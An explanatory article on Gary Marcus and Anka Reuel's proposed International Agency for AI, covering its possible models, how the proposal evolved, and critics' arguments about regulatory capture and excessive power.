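# Gary Marcus's call for an international AI agency and its critics

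## What Marcus and Reuel proposed

The International Agency for AI (IAAI) is a proposed world body for governing artificial intelligence. Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel put the idea forward in The Economist on 18 April 2023. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, founded a machine-learning company that Uber later bought, and is best known to the public as a critic of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Reuel was then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University and a founding member of KIRA, a think-tank that promotes responsible AI. Marcus repeated the case before the US Senate a month later and returned to international governance in his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*. Supporters and critics disagree mainly on whether AI companies would come to control the agency, whether it would hold too much power, and whether states would join it and make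 it work. Their answers depend a good deal on which version of the agency they have in mind, because Marcus has described several.

### The article in The Economist

Marcus and Reuel began *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* with the possible harms of AI. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had warned that chatbots might greatly increase cybercrime. Many AI experts feared a flood of misinformation before the 2024 American presidential election. Scientists had warned that people could use the new tools to design deadly toxins, and others speculated about a long-term risk to humanity.

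Marcus and Reuel put part of the blame on the technology. Even specialists find it hard to tell why a large language model, the kind of system underneath ChatGPT, gives a particular answer. These models also sometimes "hallucinate", or produce false statements. Their example was a law professor whom ChatGPT falsely accused of sexual harassment. After an opinion piece tried to explain the mistake, Microsoft's Bing Chat made a similar one, citing a newspaper report whose meaning it had reversed. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had acknowledged 12 serious concerns about its GPT-4 model, by Marcus and Reuel's count, without a firm solution to any of them.

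Governments were responding to AI separately. Marcus and Reuel counted 37 regulations mentioning AI in the previous year. (In Fox News' *Do we need a UN for AI?* Marcus spoke of 37 countries with new AI laws, which is a different claim.) Italy had banned ChatGPT, American states were passing different laws, and Britain planned to split oversight among several existing agencies. Marcus and Reuel contrasted these differences with a broad agreement on principles such as safety, transparency, privacy and fairness. They also cited a poll by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, in which 91% of 13,000 people across 11 countries agreed that AI needs careful management. That statement is easy to agree with, and someone who does might want a national regulator or a court to do the managing, so the poll supports the essay's urgency better than its remedy.

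Marcus and Reuel called for the immediate creation of a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency, backed by governments, large technology companies, universities, non-profits and the wider public. They wrote that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had said two days earlier that the time for such an agency had come. The Decoder, in *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*, described Pichai's view more mildly, reporting that he thought there should eventually be global guidelines.

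Marcus and Reuel explained their proposal mostly through three examples of what the agency would work on. In one, an employer feeds a job candidate's entire file into ChatGPT and asks for a judgment. People have long agreed that a candidate's gender should not affect the answer, but nobody had a way to make sure that the chatbot would ignore it. Marcus and Reuel called this an "off-label" use, borrowing the term for prescribing a drug outside its approved purpose. They wanted the agency to work out a policy for such uses while developing tools to audit them.

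Marcus and Reuel wanted the agency to start on misinformation by measuring it. The agency would build automated or partly automated tools to estimate how much misinformation there is, how fast it is growing and how much AI contributes to it. They argued that an independent body should support this work because companies might see too little profit in it. They also briefly suggested that the agency could ask how to penalise the large-scale spread of misinformation, which may concern people worried about free speech.

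Marcus and Reuel's last example was AutoGPT and BabyAGI, programs only weeks old that let amateurs chain AI systems together, so that one unreliable system directed others towards whatever goal the user had set. For cases like this, the agency would keep experts on call to give quick advice. They also repeated a suggestion from Marek Rosa, who ran an AI company, that a world with billions of such agents might need a kind of antivirus software against them.

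In these examples the agency would measure, build tools and advise, and almost none of this work needs an inspector. Yet the first precedent Marcus and Reuel chose was a body with inspection rights.

### Three models and one chatbot

That body was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose statute 81 countries approved unanimously after the second world war. Its inspectors can check whether a state is using its nuclear material as it has declared. An AI agency on this model would be an international body with rights to inspect. *Redlining the robots*, published by Cosmos, described a fuller version in which countries with advanced AI, such as the United States and China, would share some of the technology, and the agency would help hold everyone to red lines against, for instance, weaponised or uncontainable systems. Marcus and Reuel raised inspection rights as a possibility but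 did not mention sharing technology.

They called their other precedent, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), softer. ICAO sets standards for air travel, and its member states put those standards into their own law. An agency on this model would influence companies only through national governments.

Marcus's third comparison is with CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, which governments fund jointly and where scientists from many countries do research. CERN is not an arbiter, although Senator Richard Durbin described it as "the international arbiter of nuclear research, I suppose" at the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023 (*Senate Hearing 118-037*). A CERN for AI would be a publicly funded laboratory with no power to regulate.

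The difference is easiest to see in a single case. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a company plans to release a new chatbot to 100 million people. (The number is Marcus's own: he told the senators that a release on that scale should not happen without outside review.)

Under the CERN model, the agency's scientists could design better tests for bias or false medical advice and publish what they found. A company would decide when to release its AI system, and if it refused the scientists early access, they would have to test the public version after launch.

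Under the ICAO model, the agency would write a standard, which might require companies to prepare a safety case (a documented argument that the benefits outweigh the risks) and have outside experts review it before release. Companies would have to comply only in countries that had made the standard law, and national regulators would enforce it. A chatbot could therefore go on sale immediately in a country that had not adopted the standard while still waiting months for approval in one that had.

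Inspectors with powers like the IAEA's could ask for a company's model, training data and test records, and compare them with what the company had declared. They could report a false declaration to the member states, but those states would probably have to impose any penalty.

As described, none of these models would have the world agency itself license the chatbot. Marcus did want someone to hold that power, and told the Senate that he gravitated towards the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a medicine before a company can sell it. In GZERO Media's *Regulating AI* he argued that each nation should have its own AI agency or cabinet-level post, with the same safety standards across countries. Together, these statements suggest that national regulators would approve or reject AI systems and a world body would keep their rules consistent. Whether nuclear material and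 aircraft are good guides to regulating software is a separate dispute.

### How the proposal changed

Marcus first proposed a laboratory, a CERN for AI, in The New York Times in 2017. He was then thinking about medicine, and he later recalled in *Controlling AI* (Marcus, 2023) that the proposal drew "relatively little response". In a newsletter post in autumn 2023, he summarized his original argument that some problems in AI may be too complex for any single laboratory and not profitable enough for the large companies. The Economist essay used the same reasoning for its misinformation tools, but by then the proposal had changed from a laboratory to an agency that would also work on policy.

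Marcus presented the agency at a TED conference in the same month. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, he wrote that he had since spent all his time gathering collaborators and talking to leaders in government, business and science, and he appealed to philanthropists for help.

Marcus returned to the idea of a laboratory in the Senate, saying that "ultimately, we may need something like CERN", this time devoted to AI safety. But he also pointed the senators to the Economist essay, and their questions to him were about regulation. Durbin asked how an international authority could get the power to regulate everyone fairly. Marcus answered that this was probably over his pay grade, but that he would like to see it happen, with the United States in the lead. When Senator Chris Coons asked which international body should convene the discussion, Marcus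 said that the United Nations and its agency UNESCO should be at the table, and noted that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had been working on the subject. He said he did not feel qualified to name the right model. Later he urged quick international meetings with people who know how agencies grow. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who sat beside him, also backed a global approach and cited the IAEA as a precedent.

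About a week later, in *AI isn’t over yet nor yet in the right place*, his slides for a talk at the International Monetary Fund, Marcus listed the agency second among five suggestions, after a national agency for each country. He added that "voluntary is a good start; maybe not enough in long run". He didn't specify whether he meant voluntary for states or for companies, but either way he was thinking of powers that might grow. He also sketched a hopeful future, in which a global agency was created in 2023, and a bleak one, in which people concerned with AI safety and people concerned with AI ethics could not agree on which risks to address, and Congress gave up in disgust.

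Marcus (2023) gave the world body its most modest role in *Replies to Senate Queries*, his written answers of 13 June. In a single line, he recommended "working towards a global AI agency to coordinate international policy". He proposed much firmer powers in the same answers, including a national agency, an FDA-like review of large releases and audits that companies could not refuse, but did not assign any of them to the global agency. That same month he welcomed a call by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, for a CERN for AI and something like an IAEA for AI, both of which he found in line with his hopes.

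By the summer Marcus was also working outside governments. *Jumpstarting AI Governance* announced the Center for the Advancement of Trustworthy AI, which he was launching with Reuel and the scholar Karen Bakker, with the philanthropic firm Omidyar Network as first partner. It would offer "governance-in-a-box", meaning ready-made tools, training and advice for countries without the expertise to write their own AI rules. Marcus reasoned that if enough countries adopted the same package, the big companies would have to take it seriously. This is close to the ICAO model without the treaty. He did not mean the Center to replace government action, and that autumn he again argued for a CERN for AI safety together with global governance.

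In *Gary Marcus Taming Silicon Valley*, DataEthics.eu lists "International AI Governance" as one of eleven recommendations in Marcus's book *Taming Silicon Valley*, alongside others such as data rights, liability and independent oversight. It notes that the part of the book containing these recommendations deals largely with American politics. In the interview *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024), Hendrix and Marcus discussed an American agency, and Hendrix quoted the book's view that creating it was the single best thing Congress could do.

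Marcus seems to have been sure the world needed some such body but unsure what kind, and he was open about that. His answers to Durbin and Coons fit this reading. The history could also be read as a plan in stages, with research and voluntary coordination first and stronger powers if those failed, which fits the note on the IMF slide. His uncertainty makes the proposal hard to criticise fairly, because objections to intrusive inspectors don't apply if the agency is a laboratory, and complaints that it would be too weak don't apply if it has inspection rights.

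### The cost of a separate model for every country

Marcus's argument that common rules would serve the companies' own interests hardly changed from text to text. Training a large model is expensive, and he told the senators that if every country makes its own rules, a company might need some 190 models, one per country, and still more if Missouri and California differ. In the post on governance-in-a-box, the number was 193. The extra training would also use a great deal of energy, with consequences for the climate. He thought companies might therefore support a global agency.

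How far this applies depends on the rule. Many rules concern the service around a model, such as a label on AI-generated images, a minimum age, or a list of requests to refuse. A company can often vary these by country without retraining the model. At the same hearing, Altman described systems that work within wide bounds set by society and let each user choose among values within those bounds, so a single model would have many settings.

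Rules about training data are harder to satisfy in this way. In his written answers, Marcus recommended that companies train on copyrighted work only if the owner has opted in. If one large country adopted that rule and another did not, a company might have to train a second model, follow the stricter rule everywhere or leave a market. The figure of 190 is therefore better read as a worst case than a forecast, though the cost behind it is real. The argument supports common standards, which either an agency on the ICAO model or an ordinary treaty could supply, but it gives companies no reason to want inspectors.

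### Since the book

Marcus appears to have written little about the agency since 2024. None of the articles that Fortune lists under his name for 2025 and 2026 mentions an international body in its title. They cover the Chinese company DeepSeek, the limits of ever-larger models and AI's effect on jobs; one from May 2026, written with two co-authors, is about the 1,200 AI bills in the United States. In October 2025 he closed a conference called Govern or Be Governed, but even there the conversation opened with the question of an AI bubble (Zuckerman, 2025, *Govern or Be Governed*). The titles of his newsletter posts from October and early November 2026 are about falling markets, Anthropic's share offering and attacks on American banks by AI agents.

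Titles are weak evidence. One of those posts reports on a meeting with Pope Leo XIV, where global governance could easily have come up, and nothing in the list suggests that Marcus has changed his mind. But the subject is no longer a leading topic in his writing, as it was in the spring of 2023, and *Taming Silicon Valley* seems to be the last book in which he discussed it.

Others still argue for an international AI agency. In their July 2026 article *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Hall and the legal scholar Simon Chesterman called one an urgent need and saw that month's UN meetings in Geneva as a chance to begin building it. They were replying to Altman, who had just proposed a "simple framework" for advanced AI. They granted that a US-led forum would be better than leaving each country to improvise, but they did not want a few companies or powerful states to decide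 the technology's direction.

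## Would companies capture the agency?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it should be regulating. An AI company could gain from it by getting rules so weak that they change nothing, or so costly that only large companies can afford to obey them. The proposal looks exposed to both. Marcus and Reuel wanted large technology companies among the agency's backers, and Marcus told the Senate that with bipartisan support "we might get the companies on board".

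### Why an agency might fail

Senator Josh Hawley raised this objection bluntly at the May 2023 hearing, which Hendrix (2023) published in *Transcript*. Agencies, he said, "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and he thought a hundred years of American history showed this. He proposed instead that Congress create a federal right of action, so that anyone harmed by generative AI, for instance through false medical or election information, could sue the company alone or in a class action. The proposal is attractive because a company can't cultivate every judge and jury the way it can cultivate one regulator over many years.

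Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, was friendlier to an agency. But Blumenthal, who had been attorney general of Connecticut for 20 years, warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around 'em" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. For every success in regulation, he said, you can think of five failures. His examples included the FDA, Marcus's preferred model for a national regulator, and the IAEA, the first precedent in the Economist essay. On Blumenthal's account, a company that knows more than the officials can make them rely on what it tells them, without corrupting anyone. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI in general: policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for help to dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own.

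During the hearing, Altman listed the rules he would want, starting with a licensing agency. Senator John Kennedy then asked whether he would be qualified to administer them, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. When Kennedy asked whether other people would be qualified, Altman offered to recommend some. The leading company was then in a position to suggest its own regulators, which could happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

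Michael Rosen, a lawyer and fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think-tank, reviewed *Taming Silicon Valley* in the Washington Free Beacon under the title *AI in the Crosshairs*. He argued that the AI giants mostly seek regulation to lock in their lead and keep out smaller competitors. He would prefer rigorous guidelines adopted across the industry by companies of different sizes. He believes that industry associations can make such guidelines independent and enforceable, and that they would serve developers and users far better than national or international bodies. He referred readers to his forthcoming book for the explanation.

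### Altman's motives

Marcus recalled in *Two models of AI oversight* that Altman told him just before the hearing he liked the idea of an international agency. Marcus said Altman should tell the Senate, but did not expect him to. Altman did, and he also asked for an American agency that could grant and withdraw licences for powerful models. Senator Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

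Some of Altman's testimony doesn't fit Rosen's reading well. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman warned against burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. He wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and suggested that strict licensing should begin only above a threshold of computing power or, preferably, capability. He also said that he held no equity in OpenAI.

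Other parts of Altman's testimony fit the concern about capture fairly well. Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to control the most advanced models, and Altman saw benefits as well as danger, since there would be fewer developers to watch closely. He had an interest in that answer because he expected to run one of those companies. A threshold that exempts a start-up today will also apply to it later, at about the point where it becomes a serious competitor.

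The industry was also divided. Christina Montgomery of IBM at first told the senators that she did not think a new agency was necessary, and argued for rules on high-risk uses of AI that existing regulators could enforce. Rosen's claim that the giants largely want regulation is too broad, given what these two companies said.

Marcus sat three feet from Altman, watched his body language, and thought him at least partly sincere. But he thought Altman's sincerity hardly mattered, because Microsoft, as he understood it, had access to OpenAI's models and could race ahead with them whatever Altman wanted. By September 2024 he was much harsher. In the interview with Hendrix about his book, he guessed that OpenAI would become a surveillance company and said that Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, might be the worst example of an executive who warns of catastrophe and does nothing to slow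 the race towards it. His point about Microsoft didn't depend on his opinion of the executives. An agency has to keep working after a sincere chief executive leaves or loses an argument with investors.

### Marcus's remedies

Marcus himself had warned of regulatory capture when Welch asked him about the perils of an agency. He described a government that appears to act while "nothing really happens" except that the burden keeps small companies out. A few weeks later, in *Two models of AI oversight*, he wrote that this was what worried him. He argued that rules might turn out well if scientists, ethicists and representatives of civil society took part in making them, but probably not if big technology companies wrote them without outside input. A meeting that May between Vice-President Kamala Harris and technology executives, with scientists scarcely mentioned, had made him uneasy.

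Marcus was gloomier a year later in *We can't trust the fox to guard the henhouse*, where he described a closed meeting on AI that Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had held in September 2023. The only attendee he would have called an independent scientist was Deb Raji, a doctoral student. A well-connected friend had told him that everyone in Washington who hoped to leave after the election wanted a job at an AI company. Marcus noted that nearly all of these officials were underpaid, and officials who hope to work for AI companies have a reason to go easy on them.

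Marcus proposed many safeguards against capture. Independent scientists would examine systems before wide release, governments would approve large deployments, and outsiders would audit them afterwards. Companies would have to be open about their models and data, and strong liability laws would make them responsible for harm. In his book, as quoted by Rosen, he calls for "multiple layers of oversight".

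Only some of these measures bear on capture. An approval process may keep a dangerous product off the market, but it is also what a company would most like to control, and the cost of passing it might shut out a small rival. Transparency helps more. Marcus complained to the senators that outsiders did not know what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. If outside scientists can see the data and run their own tests, officials no longer have to take the company's word, which answers a large part of Blumenthal's worry. Access before release has the same benefit, and it comes when a regulator can still stop the product.

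A company would have to win over several bodies instead of one if oversight had several layers. That protection would be weaker if those bodies all hired from the same small pool of experts or relied on the same test results.

Marcus and Hawley were closest on liability, although they seemed to be arguing about it. Marcus said Hawley's plan would make a lot of lawyers wealthy and work too slowly, since litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether litigation would really be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways it would. He also said the law has no good way of dealing with someone who produces billions of pieces of misinformation. But he did not want to rule out lawsuits.

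Hawley answered that the mere threat of a lawsuit is powerful. This is a good answer, because a company may change its behaviour long before any verdict. The threat works best when a particular person has been harmed and can trace the harm to a particular system. A general loss of trust in the news is hard to bring to court. Lawsuits therefore can't replace an agency for everything Marcus worried about, but people could still sue if the agency became too lenient.

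### Who would appoint and pay the scientists?

Most of the other safeguards need independent people to carry them out. In the week of the hearing, TechCrunch asked Marcus whether everyone who understood these systems already worked for a company. He named himself and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as people who did not, and said 100,000 computer scientists had some relevant expertise, not all of them under contract to Google or Microsoft. He conceded that finding enough auditors, and giving them a reason to do the work, was "a real worry". When asked about a role for himself, he said he was interested and thought he had a good, neutral voice.

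Marcus did not tell the interviewer who would appoint or pay the auditors. The figure of 100,000 is less reassuring than it sounds, because far fewer people can find the weaknesses of a leading model, and the companies compete for those people. Marcus also judges a scientist's independence by whether they work for one of the companies. A professor would pass that test even if their laboratory depended on a company's grants or they needed the company's goodwill to get access to its models.

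Experts on AI policy have noticed this problem. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February of that year, mostly with Americans in government, universities, think-tanks and advocacy groups. They approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the interviewer showed the experts a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

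Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13. "Academic capture", in which companies shape research agendas or promote particular researchers who then influence policymakers, came up in ten, and companies' control over what officials learn came up in nine. The remedy Marcus relied on most is thus, in the view of many of these experts, also a way for companies to gain influence.

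The interviews offer less support for Rosen's view. Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another said that AI developers were not yet trying to shut out rivals because their products were not yet commercially successful, which was truer in early 2024 than it is now. Wei and colleagues also reported that large corporations may have more control over trade associations' decisions than small ones do, and that the associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI. An industry association would therefore need protection from its biggest members before it could do the job Rosen has in mind.

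These are the impressions of a small group, some of whom the researchers found through personal referrals, and the number of interviews that mention a method doesn't measure how much influence it has. Most of the experts did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy, although many were uneasy about the companies' influence. Wei and colleagues also cite firmer evidence of that influence, a finding that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them.

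They recommend research funding from outside industry, publicly owned computing facilities, better pay for regulators and stricter checks for conflicts of interest, which would fill part of the gap in Marcus's answer. These measures would not address a different kind of capture, which *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises as an argument against any central government regulator. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies may lose work or income to AI, and they could also press a regulator to protect them. Independent scientists would do little to prevent this, since some of them are university teachers themselves.

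### From a national regulator to a world body

In Washington, Marcus was mostly describing safeguards for an American agency. How well they would protect an international one depends on the model.

A laboratory like CERN could not approve or forbid anything, so no company could use it to shut out a rival. Companies could still influence what it studied, for instance by offering early access to their systems for only some kinds of research. Under the ICAO model, companies would have reason to push for a weak standard, because it would benefit them in every country that wrote it into law without their having to lobby each government separately. Inspectors would be harder to mislead if they could run their own tests, but they would need the same scarce experts as everyone else.

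An international agency would be harder for companies to capture than a national one in one respect, because most countries have no leading AI company to protect and their delegates would have less reason to go easy on the industry. But the governments that do host such companies would also send delegates, who could present a company's wishes as a national position, so keeping the agency's own staff independent would not be enough. If Silicon Valley has as much influence over Washington as Marcus wrote in 2024, an American delegate would bring that influence into the agency.

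Hawley's remedy would work only in national courts, because no world court hears a private citizen's claim against an AI company. International organisations are usually immune from lawsuits in national courts, so people could not easily sue the agency itself for negligence.

Marcus and Reuel specified that the agency should be neutral and non-profit, but that doesn't settle who would fund it. Marcus himself gave senators a reason not to rely on non-profit status. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a mission to benefit humanity, and he told them that seven years later it was largely beholden to Microsoft. To guard against capture more effectively than the agency's legal form would, a founding treaty could require states to fund the agency, bar it from taking money from companies, and make senior staff wait some years before joining one.

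### The White House accord and Amodei's plan

The dispute about motives returned on a larger scale in September 2026. Amodei called for slower, more closely supervised AI development, and within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that Trump called "morally binding".

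*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) described the accord's terms. Each company would set up internal controls and partner with an independent external auditor to assess whether they worked. A committee of the company's own board would then evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump said that about ten people would watch over the whole enterprise and that he would choose someone to oversee the accord after consulting the industry. The accord's text left open the possibility of later making these steps law.

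The accord therefore includes an outside audit, as Marcus had asked, but without the compulsion he wanted. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the company's directors decide what to do next. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. It is less clear whether the accord amounts to capture. Under the definition Wei and colleagues use, industry influence must produce a result that harms the public interest. The companies clearly had influence, since they signed the document, but strict audits could still lead to a decent result.

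By the end of November, Amodei was asking for more than the accord. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summarised his new plan, which included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the laboratories. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or release. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that it imposed fixed costs that big laboratories could absorb, and that it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In September, as *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported, Sacks had said that product liability, not an approval regime, should discipline AI companies, which is close to what Hawley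 told the Senate in 2023.

Sacks is right about fixed costs, and his objection would be serious if every business that adapts a small model had to commission an audit. It is weaker against the rest of the plan. A wait of two or three months before using a new model to help build its successor would most burden the companies with the strongest models, including Amodei's own. According to the same plan, Anthropic had also recently delayed training its next model by six weeks. That is a short delay, but it is more than Marcus gave Amodei credit for in 2024, and a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would not have needed to delay its own training.

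Eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Most of the experts interviewed in 2024 had feared this outcome, though here some of the largest companies were publicly asking for rules and the government had not supplied them. However, Wei and colleagues found that many companies that favour regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

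Exempting small models would address Sacks's complaint, but safety advocates have long warned that people can download such models and remove most of their safeguards. An international agency would also have to decide which models to exempt, and the companies most affected by that decision would know the most about where to set the threshold.

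## Would the agency have too much power?

Even an agency that no company controlled could do harm by using or gaining more power over people, speech or technology than its purpose justifies. Roger Koppl raised this objection soon after the Economist article appeared, in *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, published by the Reason Foundation, an American libertarian think-tank. The foundation describes him as a professor of finance at Syracuse University who wrote *Expert Failure*. Koppl likened the proposal to a Jonathan Swift satire, but said Marcus and Reuel were serious.

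### Koppl on expert power

Koppl starts with how experts win power. He accuses Marcus and Reuel of scaring readers with deadly toxins and a risk to humanity while leaving out what AI was already doing for medicine and research. He quotes the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann, who wrote in 1966 that images of "physical doom" intimidate the public into following expert advice. But a warning can serve the person who gives it and still be true, so this is more a reason to check the warnings than to reject the agency. Some of Marcus's warnings were also less dire than Koppl suggests. He told the Senate in 2023 that AI able to replace a large share of human work might be 50 years away, and many of the harms he described came from chatbots being unreliable. But he also said that "democracy itself is threatened", so Koppl's complaint about tone has some basis.

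The article promises that "society at large" would help guide the agency, but Koppl asks who will represent society and who will choose the representatives. Marcus seems to have no answer. He repeated the phrase in a blog post and invited "community input", but when he described the agency's members to Fox News, he mentioned only government officials and leading scientists. According to Fox News' *AI expert taps UN officials*, he was consulting people at the United Nations and UNESCO. Both are organisations of governments, some of which voters did not choose.

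A seat for the public might not protect speech anyway. The Future of Free Speech, a think-tank, surveyed 33 countries, and its head described the results in an article for FIRE, an American free-speech organisation. In every country, fewer than half of respondents supported letting AI generate potentially offensive content, such as insults to religious beliefs or the national flag, although most democracies would protect such speech. People may be stricter about chatbots than about each other, so the survey doesn't show that they want censorship in general. But an agency that represented world opinion would probably want tighter limits on AI content than many democracies put on their citizens' speech.

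Koppl is most persuasive on misinformation. Marcus and Reuel suggested that the agency could ask how spreading misinformation on a wide scale "might be penalized". Koppl turns this into a prediction that experts will decide what is misinformation and that people will be penalised for spreading it. Their article gives the agency no power to punish anyone, and Koppl admits that governments would have to impose any penalties. His better point, which holds even if only governments can punish, is that a president or king who wanted to silence a critic could say that the agency's experts, and not the government, had found the critic's statements false.

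Koppl, of Syracuse University, compares the agency to the Disinformation Governance Board, which the Biden administration announced in 2022 and soon disbanded. "Biden Establishes a Ministry of Truth", which he had co-written for *The Wall Street Journal*, says the board was meant to counter misinformation about homeland security, especially about irregular migration and Russia. The article attacks the board for relying on "truth experts".

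Marcus gave this worry some support when he told Fox News that an agency could help countries "try to figure out common penalties" for people who use chatbots to produce falsehoods in bulk. In his written answers to senators, he also wanted to hold companies responsible when others use their tools to mass-produce harmful misinformation. Neither aim would apply to someone who posts a false claim of their own. However, "wide-scale spreading" is a looser phrase than mass production, since a single post can reach millions of people without AI. A company that faces penalties may also make its chatbot refuse whole subjects to be safe, which would affect everyone who uses it.

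Even measuring misinformation carries some of this risk, because counting false statements requires deciding which ones are false. Marcus told Senator Booker that good tools for detecting and labelling misinformation did not exist yet and that scientists would have to build them. A government could use such a tool on its opponents' writing. The agency could reduce the danger by publishing its methods and overall totals but never rulings on named people or individual articles.

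Koppl concludes that experts who are given power will abuse it sooner or later. He probably doesn't mean this so broadly that it would rule out food inspectors, because he grants that the nuclear and aviation agencies have measurable goals. If an inspector misreports a stock of uranium, a colleague can weigh it again. It is much harder to show that an expert was wrong to call a political claim misleading.

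His last fear is that governments would use the agency to monitor AI and punish "anyone not using it for approved purposes". The article proposes nothing close to this, although the term "off-label" may have encouraged his fear by suggesting that every AI system has a list of approved uses. Doctors can generally prescribe drugs off-label legally, so the comparison implies less strict control than it seems to.

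### Thierer on the dangers of control

Two months after the Economist article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made a broader case in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He asks whether efforts to control AI worldwide could create greater dangers than they remove. His example of a global regulator is a "hypothetical International AI Organization" from a 2018 paper by Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith. He cites Marcus in the same discussion, but for an essay about pausing AI. His argument therefore applies to Marcus and Reuel's proposal only as far as their agency resembles the regulators he has in mind.

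One of those dangers is lost innovation. Thierer prefers "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to develop new technology, to the precautionary principle, under which developers generally have to wait for a regulator's approval. He argues that waiting raises prices, slows growth, reduces employment and keeps people from learning by trial and error. A blocked technology might also have reduced some other risk to life. He cites the claim that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power and advanced aviation in the United States. He accepts some exceptions to permissionless innovation, such as lethal autonomous weapons and police use of facial recognition.

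Marcus's preferred licence is close to what Thierer opposes. But Marcus wanted national regulators to grant it, and a national regulator, not the IAEA, also licensed American reactors. Much of this objection is therefore about the FDA-like national regulators Marcus wanted, rather than his international agency. An international agency would add a separate danger, because common standards would make it harder to compare the effects of different rules. While rules differ, people can see what happens in countries where they are looser, and an overcautious regulator has to explain why neighbouring countries are doing well.

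Thierer worries about surveillance because he thinks the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposals could become the basis for future regulation. Bostrom listed five ways to control dangerous technology, from more careful risk assessment to surveillance that could stop destructive acts before they happen. Thierer points out that uranium is scarce and hard to handle, while code is intangible and people can do AI research at home on ordinary computers. A regulator trying to catch every dangerous project might therefore have to watch a great many people. Thierer rejects mass surveillance as unworkable and unwise.

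How much surveillance the agency would need depends on what it regulates. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so inspectors could oversee training by visiting data centres, without monitoring people's personal computers. But when a company lets people download a capable model, enforcing rules about its use would require finding out what those people do with it.

On the blog Technology Liberation Front, Thierer cites as a warning Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life would end before the end of the century unless the world united under a single government with a monopoly on major weapons. Russell was wrong, and Thierer is thankful that no such government was formed, because it would have brought "different existential risks". He presumably means something like a tyranny that nobody could flee or defeat.

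The example is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom. It is a weaker argument against the agency, because Marcus and Reuel did not propose to give it weapons or to abolish national governments. The world also got through those decades with some international cooperation, including arms treaties and the IAEA, though without Russell's government. Thierer himself notes that the number of nuclear weapons fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000. He credits international efforts with some of this decline, but says that nobody can separate their effect from that of the weapons' cost.

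Thierer would prefer many international bodies, most of them outside government, that coordinate national policies, keep countries talking and encourage voluntary norms. This is close to Marcus's most modest version of the agency, which would only "coordinate international policy", though they would still disagree about whether a single body should do the coordinating.

### Marcus's limits on review

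Marcus seems never to have replied to Koppl or Thierer directly, so readers have to infer his answer from things he said for other reasons. The original article cited the gentler precedent of aviation before anyone had criticised it. Three days later, *The world's very big AI test* (Wright, 2023) repeated the description of that precedent as "a softer kind of model".

Marcus came closest to answering a critic in an exchange at the Senate hearing, which Hendrix transcribed. He had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Senator Blumenthal said that the rest of the world would not wait. Marcus replied that research, which "surely we need to do to keep pace with our foreign rivals", is different from deployment on a massive scale. He said a company could release a system to a million or even ten million people and discover the problems before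 it reached a hundred million. This answers part of Thierer's objection, because people could still learn by trial and error, although Marcus was not defending the agency when he said it.

In his written answers a month later, Marcus proposed minimal requirements, such as simple registration, for small research deployments, so a university laboratory would face little burden. Larger deployments would face much more scrutiny, and examiners could demand more detail and further safeguards. He proposed these rules for an American regulator, though, and they would limit the international agency only if they applied there too.

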